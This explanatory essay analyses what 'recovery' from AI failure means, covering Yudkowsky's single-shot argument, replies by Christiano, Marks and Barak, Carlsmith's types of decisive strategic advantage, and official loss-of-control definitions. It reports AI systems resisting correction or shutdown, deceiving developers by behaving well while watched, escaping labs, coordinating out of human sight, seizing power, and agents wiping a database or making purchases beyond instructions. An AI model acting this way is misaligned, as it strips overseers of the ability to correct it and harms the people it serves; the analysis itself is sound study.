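# Survival, control and long-run prospects: three senses of recovery from AI failure

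## Three meanings of recovery after an AI failure

In the study of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, recovery concerns what people could still keep, or win back, after an advanced AI system has gone badly wrong. Writers on AI risk use "recovery" in three senses. It can mean that humans are still alive, that people have regained control over AI systems, or that humanity can still reach a good future.

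Two imagined cases show how an outcome can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. In a quiet takeover, AI systems take charge of governments, armies and industry with little bloodshed. Billions of people go on living, many in more comfort than before, but they can never again overrule the AI systems. In a survived disaster, an AI system sets off a catastrophe that kills a third of humanity before engineers shut the system down. The survivors rebuild over several generations and decide for themselves what AI to build next, if any. The survived disaster is much worse by death toll, but anyone who cares most about who governs afterwards will consider the quiet takeover worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concludes from a similar contrast that mortality alone cannot measure how severe such an event is.

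The distinction bears on the single-shot premise, the claim that a failure with sufficiently powerful AI rules out another attempt, so the first attempt that matters must succeed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the premise its best-known wording in 2022. He wrote that people need to get alignment, the fit between an AI system's aims and what its makers intend, right on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt whose failure would prevent further attempts. His reason was that a failure with a system clever enough to be dangerous "kills everybody on Earth and then we don't get to try again".

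In that sentence, death is what prevents another attempt. A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, applies the idea more broadly, to any project in which a bad enough failure rules out another try. One of its examples is the French defence against Germany in 1940. France lost that campaign and could not run it again, yet most French people lived through the occupation, and in 1944 Allied armies and the Resistance began to drive the Germans out. So a country can have only one try at a war and still, with outside help, recover from losing it. Much of the debate about AI relies on a similarly broad concept, the decisive strategic advantage, which is a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. This definition covers both death and disempowerment, which would leave people in very different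 positions.

### What would count as recovery

Survival, the least demanding sense, means that some human beings remain alive after the failure. Its opposite is extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki take in the strict biological sense that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. The definition does not depend on who survives, where, or how well they live, so "humanity survived" means little without the number of survivors and their condition. The date also matters, because people alive a year after a disaster may be too few or too scattered to have descendants, in which case extinction is on its way but has not happened. Survival is an odd thing to call recovery, because people can avoid extinction but cannot recover from it.

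Regaining control means recovering the practical ability to stop, correct or replace the AI systems that hold power. A parliament might keep the legal right to switch off a system that runs the food supply and still have no real option of doing so. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people must be able to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, through suitable institutions, but they need not supervise everything. They also point out that switching off one system may not stop a process in which other systems and people have already acted on its outputs.

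Who has to regain control is harder to settle. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a loss of human influence so complete that it excludes both democratic decisions and the whims of a single dictator. By that standard, a dictator who gained control of the off switch would have restored human influence, though most people would benefit little. A claim that "humanity" has regained control therefore needs to specify which humans. The definition sets no deadline, so control regained after eighty years of AI rule would still count. Whether it happens may depend on work done long before the failure. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people may be able to recover from a loss of control, but only if they have systems at every relevant level that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

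Long-run prospects are how good a future humanity and its descendants or successors can still reach. Recovery in this sense requires enough knowledge, people and capacity to make a good future reachable again, but today's states, companies and technologies need not be restored. Most of those with a stake in it are not yet born, and on some views they need not be human. The timescale is very long, so a dark age of five centuries could count as only a delay. What makes a future good depends partly on values, so two people who agree on every fact about an outcome may disagree about whether prospects have recovered.

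Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare interrupting a harmful process to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. The comparison helps to distinguish control from prospects. Regaining control stops the row, but whether prospects recover depends on how many dominoes have fallen by then and whether anyone can set enough of them upright.

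### "Not yet" and "never"

The single-shot premise is a claim about permanence, which is difficult to observe. Suppose a society under AI rule has a constant 1 percent chance of regaining control each year. The chance that it will still be under AI rule is about 90 percent after ten years and more than one in three after a century, but given enough time it is almost certain to regain control. Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year as the AI systems entrench themselves. This society has about a 98 percent chance of still being under AI rule after ten years, and its chance of ever regaining control was only about 2 percent from the start. An observer in the tenth year would most likely find both societies still under AI rule.

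The numbers are invented, but they show why a record of failure cannot settle whether a loss is irreversible. That depends on whether something keeps closing the routes back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that an analyst who has measured non-recovery by a certain date should report exactly that, and that anyone who calls a loss irreversible should explain why the realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. They add that a low estimated chance of recovery expresses uncertainty and does not establish that recovery is impossible.

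### Takeover, loss of control, disempowerment, catastrophe

Four terms recur in this debate, and authors do not use them uniformly.

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power. This definition leaves open what happens to people afterwards, and Bales distinguishes three possibilities. AI systems might actively exercise illegitimate power over people (domination). They might destroy people's capacity to find food and shelter, form relationships and build decent lives (incapacitation). Or humanity could lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). The people in the quiet takeover are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

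Loss of control is the least consistently defined of the four. In the broadest usage, it is already happening. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, even temporarily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models similarly refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI experts, uses a much narrower definition, limited to scenarios with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This could count as a loss of control under the European wording,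 but under the narrower kind of definition it was only an accident, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting the cases by degree. "Deviation" causes some harm and is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction. They based the scheme on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Because they lacked better data, they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. This is reasonable for blackouts and pandemics, where a longer event usually does more economic damage. But the chart leaves out the quiet takeover,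 both because this method cannot capture a permanent outcome that does little economic damage and because they left human disempowerment outside their scope.

In permanent disempowerment, people are alive but have lost meaningful influence over the future, with no realistic way to restore it. This can happen without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how an economy might drift away from human needs as AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to meet basic needs even though measured wealth is high. Disempowered people could also live comfortably. Some authors use the term more broadly. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment. This is defensible, since the dead have no influence, but it means readers can't tell from a probability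 of "disempowerment" whether anyone is expected to be alive.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run prospects. A disaster that kills billions is not one if the survivors can rebuild and go on to a good future.

### Which combinations are possible

Each of the three senses may hold or fail, which gives eight combinations. Several of the examples below come from a list of twelve futures in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017) summarised the list in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In the control column, "yes" also covers failures in which people never lost control.

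| People alive | People in control | Good prospects | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived disaster: a third of humanity dies, engineers shut the AI down, people rebuild | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | No | Survivors destroy the AI but can never rebuild more than a poor, fragile society | Possible |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Benevolent Dictator": an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve | Disputed |
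| Yes | No | No | "Zookeeper": an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like caged animals | Possible |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Impossible |
| No | Yes | No | None | Impossible |
| No | No | Yes | "Descendants": AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | Disputed |
| No | No | No | "Conquerors": an AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | Possible |

The impossible rows follow from the definitions. Only living people can have control, so a world without people has none. This can be less obvious if survivors shut down the AI and then die out from the damage it had already done, but they would have had control only while they were alive.

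The "Descendants" row is disputed because of the word "successors". Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential only on the assumption that it also ends the prospects that matter, and they accept that an analyst who counts a civilisation of non-human heirs among those prospects would have to revise the classification. Whether AI systems could be heirs in this sense is a question about what is valuable, which counting deaths cannot answer.

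People disagree about the "Benevolent Dictator" row for another reason. Some think a future in which humans cannot change course is a poor one, however pleasant. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the work on economic drift, argues instead that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could do better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. Bales, who mostly leaves the ethics aside, notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from the loss of democratic control. But the argument for a handover assumes that the AI is aligned, which is in doubt after an AI failure, so it is less reassuring here than in a debate about deliberate delegation.

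Even the row in which people survive and keep control but lose their prospects has borderline cases. Conn's list includes "1984", in which a human-led surveillance state permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence, and "Reversion", in which people return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. Tegmark presents both as ways to avoid superintelligence, but a frightened population might choose either after a disaster. People would be firmly in charge in both cases, and some would consider the future lost, though others would consider it saved, at least under "Reversion".

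Control requires survivors, and this is the only entailment among the three senses that is beyond dispute. People can survive without control, as in the quiet takeover. Control does not guarantee good prospects, because people can make choices that close off a good future, or inherit a ruined world. Whether good prospects require human survival depends on whether non-human successors count, and whether they require human control depends on whether a future that people do not steer can be good.

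For a given hazardous process *F*, Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate probability of avoiding each of three permanent endpoints: extinction, the loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and the loss of meaningful human agency. The probability for extinction is Q_bio = P(not E_bio | F), where E_bio is the event that humanity dies out, and the other two have the same form. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of avoiding all three endpoints only if the endpoints are independent, given *F*. They are unlikely to be, because extinction also ends human agency, and the same surviving institutions may protect both civilisation and control. If each probability were 80 percent, multiplication would give 51 percent, but the chance of avoiding all three would be 80 percent if the failures always occurred together.

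## The view that failure is final because everyone dies

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, the 2022 essay that contains the line about the first critical try, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". If this test is taken literally, the quiet takeover passes it, since billions of people survive. Yudkowsky was not recommending such an outcome, but he thought that nearly all of the difficulty lay in keeping anyone alive, and that developers who could do that could probably do much better with slightly more effort. He therefore had little reason to discuss control or long-run prospects separately from survival.

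In the essay's third point, Yudkowsky explains why having a single try would be so dangerous. He does not think alignment is impossible. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, he expects they would find out which ideas work within a century, but they can't go back. They also couldn't put off the attempt for long, because rival developers would catch up with the leader within a few years. Even with unlimited time to prepare, though, he thinks a single try would gravely threaten humanity.

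### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the period before AI can kill everyone from the period after. In the first period, developers can run an experiment, watch it fail and fix the fault, but in the second, a bad enough failure kills the people who would have fixed it. Developers therefore have to develop alignment methods using only systems too weak to kill them, and those methods must then work on systems that are strong enough, without a full test first.

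Many technologies go into service under conditions that differ from those in the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is a harder case because the system itself may recognise the difference. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine someone considering making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. That person could test whether Bob is trustworthy by first making him the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

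Developers could try to get round this by convincing a weak AI that it has a weapon and training it not to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would only test systems that people can fool, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one and knowing how it works. Alternatively, developers might learn to read an AI's internal states well enough to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. The prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, and nobody could fully test that theory beforehand. Newton's physics passed an enormous number of tests but breaks down near the speed of light, and the early signs that it was flawed were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object to the proposal that several superintelligences could police one another,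 because this arrangement would also have to work the first time.

Some faults may not exist in weak systems. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He suggests that, without further information, one might guess that this fault appears about midway through the order in which alignment problems arise. About half of the problems would then first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive people, which could make those problems harder to find.

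The claim that such a failure would kill everyone needs its own argument. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient means to an end, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. But they also say that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them "or, separately, to resist being aligned". An AI that could resist correction would end trial and error even if it never killed anyone.

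### Viking, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He had found that people constantly misunderstood phrases such as "you only get one try", and he hoped that examples from engineering and war would make the idea clearer.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. No technician could reach it, but engineers had foreseen that it might need repairs and had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, controllers sent an update to change how the battery discharged, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have undone the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be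 pointing but never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a means of repair does not remove the underlying danger, just as wings do not make an aeroplane weightless. Once the lander's means of repair had failed, it was as inaccessible as if it had never had one.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in September 1992, after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in a vacuum chamber and knew the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months in space. Yudkowsky takes the mission to show that good theory and careful testing can bring a project close to success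 and still not be enough. He adds that AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood its probe.

The Maginot Line was a chain of fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders relied on the dense forest of the Ardennes to slow any attack through it. They expected German troops to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would leave time to bring up French forces. They also ignored some war games that suggested the Germans might get through. In May 1940, the German army came through too fast for France to respond. Yudkowsky imagines a French official arguing in 1929 that the country would get many tries, because a war consists of many battles and the army can learn from each. He answers that all those battles together made up one try. France learned what was wrong with its defences too late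 to rebuild them.

### What each failure destroyed

Viking 1 lost its link to its controllers. The lander may well have gone on working for some time, and the controllers were unharmed, but they could no longer correct it. Of the three examples, this one most resembles a world in which people are alive but can no longer correct AI systems. An AI takeover would be worse in one respect, since the lander was not trying to keep its controllers out.

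The loss of Mars Observer is closer to a death, because the probe itself probably blew up. But its makers survived, and NASA later flew copies of most of the lost instruments on the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter. Whether a project allows a second try depends on whose project it is. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission was a single try only for the managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, and that humanity could try again.

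France lost its independence, though most of its people lived, and regained it with the help of Allied armies. In his essay, Yudkowsky says only that Germany held France through most of the war. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, one commenter pointed out that France could still resist after the Germans had crossed the border, but that driving them out was harder than stopping them would have been. France also had allies that Germany had not conquered. After an AI takeover of the whole world, humanity would have no such allies unless some AI systems remained on its side.

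None of these examples involves running out of tries because everyone died. They illustrate losing the chance to correct a mistake much more directly than they illustrate death. The same is true of gambler's ruin, the mathematical idea Yudkowsky uses to explain the French defeat, because a gambler who has lost everything is alive but has nothing left to bet. Yudkowsky chose the examples to show how hard it is to succeed without a second try, so this doesn't weaken his argument about engineering. But the examples don't support the claim that an AI failure would kill everyone, and a reader could accept every lesson he draws from them and still expect people to survive.

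### Can developers learn enough from weaker AI?

Most critics of the argument accept that there will be a critical try, but object that the argument leaves out everything that comes before it. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, replied to the 2022 essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures and can study in advance how an AI might come to deceive its developers. He also thinks alignment methods don't need to keep working through a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can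 keep training AI as its capabilities gradually grow.

Christiano is less confident about institutions, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment and so may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. Unlike Yudkowsky, he describes the danger as AI systems "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", perhaps in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity for resistance. He does not rule out that people would die, but his acceptance that there is a critical try does not seem to depend on it.

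Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, objected that Yudkowsky's phrase played down trial and error on non-critical tries. For example, AI systems might start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly pointed out that people can still learn from failures that fall short of an existential catastrophe.

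These criticisms came up again in 2026 under *Irretrievability*. One defender of Yudkowsky replied that he had never denied that people can learn from weaker AI, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. If Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, telling her that she underestimates the importance of sales doesn't answer her question. The 2022 essay gives some support to both sides. Yudkowsky writes that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems, but he spends much of the rest of the essay explaining why that information may not carry over to more powerful ones. A commenter who checked the original text judged Christiano's paraphrase mildly exaggerated and Marks's accurate.

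Marks then restated his view more precisely. At each level of AI capability there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, such as AI killing or disempowering humanity, and work done with weaker AI can change that probability substantially. This work includes alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting as much useful research as possible from the weaker systems. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. On this account, Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about a quantity, and Marks said the 2026 essay had not changed his estimate of it.

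The book led to a similar exchange. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that AI capabilities grow continuously, so people have more than one chance to get alignment right. He expects increasingly large accidents long before any AI could kill everyone. His version of the story about Bob has many generations of Bobs, who work their way up from intern to manager to mayor. For the disaster to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak accepts that people might explain away the failures they saw, but says they would then have had many chances and missed them all. Yudkowsky replied that even smooth progress leaves a gap between failures that people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer".

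These positions are compatible up to a point. Continuous progress gives people more to learn from but does not guarantee that they learn the right thing in time. Another participant in that exchange described how researchers might run out of useful failures early. Suppose misaligned AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above some capability level, X, but AI can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study misaligned systems only below X, while their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they caught might also be a poor guide to the rest, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

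If X is close to Y, or above it, Barak's optimism looks reasonable. If X is far below Y, everything could appear to go well for a long time. Barak doubts this would happen, because a misaligned AI would have to care enough about later models' success to wait for them to act. An AI that did not share its successors' goals might attempt a takeover early, despite a poor chance of success, and so give people a warning. But if misaligned systems were allied across generations, an early model would have less reason to take that risk.

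Historical cases do not show how large the gap is. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Viking 1 itself landed on Mars at the first attempt and ran for six years before the update that ended contact. The German attack through the Ardennes succeeded, although Germany, like France, could not have rerun the campaign. Having a single try makes any project harder, but the chance of success also depends on how difficult the project is and how well people understand it. Yudkowsky's case for pessimism relies heavily on his view that AI developers understand very little about what they are building.

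### What makes a try critical

One commenter on *Irretrievability* proposed calling a try critical if making it is "likely to prevent further attempts", which does not require anyone to die. Launching a superintelligence would count, because the superintelligence could probably stop people from launching others. The definition includes killing them only as an example of how it might do so. An AI that seized every large data centre but left everyone alive could also satisfy the definition.

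The commenter was answering someone who had asked whether there is any extinction threat that people get more than one shot at solving. Extinction is always irreversible, so if "one-shot" just means irreversible, the label adds nothing. The commenter distinguished a critical try from a time limit. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and there is time to launch a second mission if the first fails to deflect it. The first mission is not a critical try, even though everyone will die if people run out of time. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could find out how well it worked until the asteroid arrived.

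Other participants used the terms differently. One defined a one-shot problem as a try that is unlike all previous ones and likely to kill humanity, which is close to Yudkowsky's wording in 2022. Another, who had helped run war games about AI at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called a try critical if failure would be unacceptable, and gave the conquest of France as an example. This standard is looser, since an unacceptable failure can still be reversible.

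The same commenter expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If there were two, each with an independent one in three chance of failure, there would be about a 56 percent chance of at least one failure. Developers could reduce the number of critical tries by adding enough monitoring and redundancy to make a misaligned AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. A try with these safeguards might no longer be critical, provided that they kept working when the AI failed, unlike the Viking engineers' means of correcting mistakes, which their own mistake destroyed.

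## The view that failure is final because control cannot be regained

People can make another attempt at safe AI only if they can stop the system that failed and build a different one. They can't do that if they are dead or if AI systems have shut them out of power. Some writers therefore treat the irreversible loss of control as the decisive event, and the number of deaths as a separate question.

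Paul Christiano's recent warnings fit this view. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as people do now. In his account, anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

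A situation can meet this definition without anyone dying, because Christiano treated deaths as a likely result of a takeover and not as part of its definition. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. Wells's subheading is blunter, with AI probably killing "most of us".

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If the two estimates cover the same period, and a takeover would require such a system, they imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover once the system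 exists. Patel took the interview's tagline from Christiano's remark that "it would be hard for humanity to recover", which is weaker than saying recovery would be impossible.

### When safety depends on what AI chooses

Joe Carlsmith's account of the critical try depends on the difference between having the power to take over and using it. He identifies the critical try with the first point at which AI holds a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with bad motives might attempt a takeover before that point and fail, but afterwards it would succeed if it tried, so people are safe only if it chooses not to. The critical try therefore begins before anything has gone wrong, and it may pass without incident.

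Developers might not notice when they reach this point, because the chance that an attempted takeover would succeed might rise gradually from one AI system to the next, with no sharp threshold.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a related idea, a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a serious loss of control. The trigger could be a misaligned AI's decision or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Every change to the systems or their uses would be another "roll of the dice". Rather than pass a single test, people would have to keep preventing such triggers, or containing their effects, for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

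### Carlsmith's four types of advantage

Carlsmith does not think a single AI will inevitably become able to take over the world, and he wants people to work to prevent it. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, partly because they call for different precautions.

An AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Carlsmith roughly counts copies of a system as one agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome. A million copies of one model could therefore be a single agent, while two models from rival companies would be two agents even if they had similar goals. People could prevent this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one agent, for example by distributing power widely and continually improving defensive technology. This would be difficult if one agent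 started far ahead of the others, or could rapidly copy and improve itself.

A group of AI agents has a *coordination* advantage if its members could take over by acting together and are able to coordinate. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid, partly because of the precautions people would take against a single agent. To keep out a superintelligent hacker, a company might need a superintelligent AI to run its cybersecurity, and a country facing an AI-run army might need an AI-run army of its own. Each of these defenses makes a takeover by one agent less likely but increases the collective power of AI agents.

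People could rely less on AI agents for defence by using technology whose behaviour humans can verify, or AI tools that do not pursue goals. They could also try to prevent AI agents from communicating unmonitored. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against AI that is only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts it would hold against highly superintelligent agents working in ways humans can't follow. If AI development continues unabated, he expects some group of agents will eventually have a coordination advantage.

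The two *correlation* advantages require no coordination. AI agents have a correlation advantage when nearly all humans would end up disempowered if those agents all sought power in harmful ways within a certain period, even if each acted alone or competed with the others. The advantage is *short-term* if this would happen only when the agents acted within a relatively short period, and *long-term* if it would happen even when their attempts were spread over a relatively long one.

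Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two escapes. Agent A escapes from an AI laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country. Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that A has escaped. If the escapes are a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once. If they are six months apart, people may have recovered full control before B escapes. People could recover from either escape alone, and the danger is that a second failure happens before they have recovered from the first.

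Over a longer period, a takeover no longer requires many agents to act at nearly the same time, but people also have more time to notice and correct each failure. Carlsmith concludes that a long-term correlation advantage is easier to avoid than a short-term one, which he considers the hardest of the four to prevent.

A shared cause could lead many AI agents to seek power at around the same time, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if they acted independently. A war or natural disaster might improve many agents' chances of success at once. One agent's visible bid for power might also prompt others to join it, either because they expected it to win or because its defeat would leave them worse off. Preventing the agents from communicating in advance would not stop this.

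One commenter on Carlsmith's account argued that people could lose meaningful control without any AI, or group of AIs, first gaining a decisive advantage. Progress in AI might itself favour arrangements with less human control, and AI systems would gain their advantage afterwards. The commenter proposed a broader definition, in which a critical try starts a new process that people are unlikely to stop because they either can't or won't. The process must also have a significant chance of going badly, and going badly must greatly raise the odds of catastrophe. This definition covers a society that keeps an off switch for years but never uses it. The commenter also asked whether any person or group has the relevant kind of control today. If nobody does, the danger might be better described as a failure to gain control.

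### Killing and disempowering

Carlsmith summarises a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to "kill/disempower all humans". When he discusses advantages held by a single agent or a coordinated group, he mostly writes about AI killing all humans and taking over the world, but for correlation advantages he writes that humanity ends up "extinct/disempowered".

The difference between extinction and disempowerment matters little to his argument, because he wants to identify when people start to depend on AI's motives, and they would in either case. But it matters a lot for recovery. Extinction rules out another attempt for good, whereas AI systems that disempower people without killing them all prevent one only while they stay in power. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage can win power, but the definition does not specify how long it could keep it.

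Someone who bases the single-shot premise on loss of control doesn't need to show that AI systems would kill people, which many readers doubt. But they do need to show that people who had lost control could not regain it, whether through their own efforts or because the AI systems broke down or fought each other. Someone who expects extinction doesn't have to argue separately that the failure would be permanent, because extinction already is.

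### Must a loss of control be irreversible?

Most official definitions of loss of control do not require it to be permanent. One of the most influential comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote the first edition's definition alongside the one in the European Union's code of practice in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of the Singapore Consensus.

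| Document | What it says about regaining control | Must the loss be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | "No clear path to regaining control" | Not strictly |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | "Extremely costly or impossible" in the section on loss of control; "no clear path" in the summary and glossary | No, extreme cost is enough |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | "No clear path to regaining control" | Not strictly |
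| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | The same words, though the definition no longer gives human-level AI as its example | Not strictly |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Nothing; people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers must identify, respond to and report loss of control as a "critical safety incident" | Apparently not, since someone must be able to respond |

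People may regain control of an AI even when they have no clear way to do so at first. Stix and colleagues discuss a scenario, written by other researchers, in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. At first nobody has a clear way to regain control. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The scenario fits the first International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, even though people regain control in the end.

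The definitions also do not require anyone to die. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", and marginalised people would still be alive. The section focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. The glossary separately defines passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer exercise control, without any condition about regaining it. The Singapore Consensus covers both kinds with one definition, so under it a passive loss counts only if people have no clear path to regaining control.

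Humanity could permanently lose control over particular AI systems and still be able to keep trying to build safe AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus mentions existing AI agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and reports a fear that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". If such an agent spread so widely that nobody could ever remove it, people would have permanently lost control over it, but they might still run every government and be able to build and correct other AI systems. The single-shot premise requires a loss large enough to prevent further attempts at safe AI, and a permanent loss is not necessarily that large.

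Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU code's drafters meant its definition to include minor failures. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread widely. This would exclude trivial incidents because they are too small, whether or not people could reverse them. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also omits any condition about recovery. Its definition includes AI systems that exceed their intended scope or subvert attempts to shut them down.

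Lawmakers have good reason to leave permanence out of their definitions of loss of control, because a duty to report an incident would be of little use if it applied only once nobody could do anything about it. Researchers can also define the term broadly and still concentrate on the cases that are hardest to reverse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* does not require loss of control to be irreversible, but it reviews only AI that seeks power, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

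### Severity, persistence and people under AI rule

Stix and colleagues try to organize these definitions by measuring severity and persistence separately. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence has two parts: how hard it is to prevent the AI from taking further harmful actions, and how hard it is to halt the process it has already started. For example, if an AI released an engineered virus, switching it off would prevent further harmful actions but would not stop the virus from spreading.

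They converted their estimates of economic damage into a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, with $550 trillion at the top. Deviation, the mildest degree, covers damage up to $1.4 billion, a score of 62. They took this boundary from a US government threshold for nationally significant cyberattacks, adjusted for inflation. One of their examples of deviation is an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without consent when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. All 12 scenarios on their chart are more severe, starting at about $30 billion of damage, a score of about 71. Eight fall under bounded loss of control, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, fall under strict loss of control.

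The chart has no place for outcomes that are permanent but economically mild, because both axes use the same damage estimate. The three degrees similarly leave out outcomes with low severity and high persistence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* summarises deviation as low in both severity and persistence, bounded loss of control as high in severity but low in persistence, and strict loss of control as high in both.

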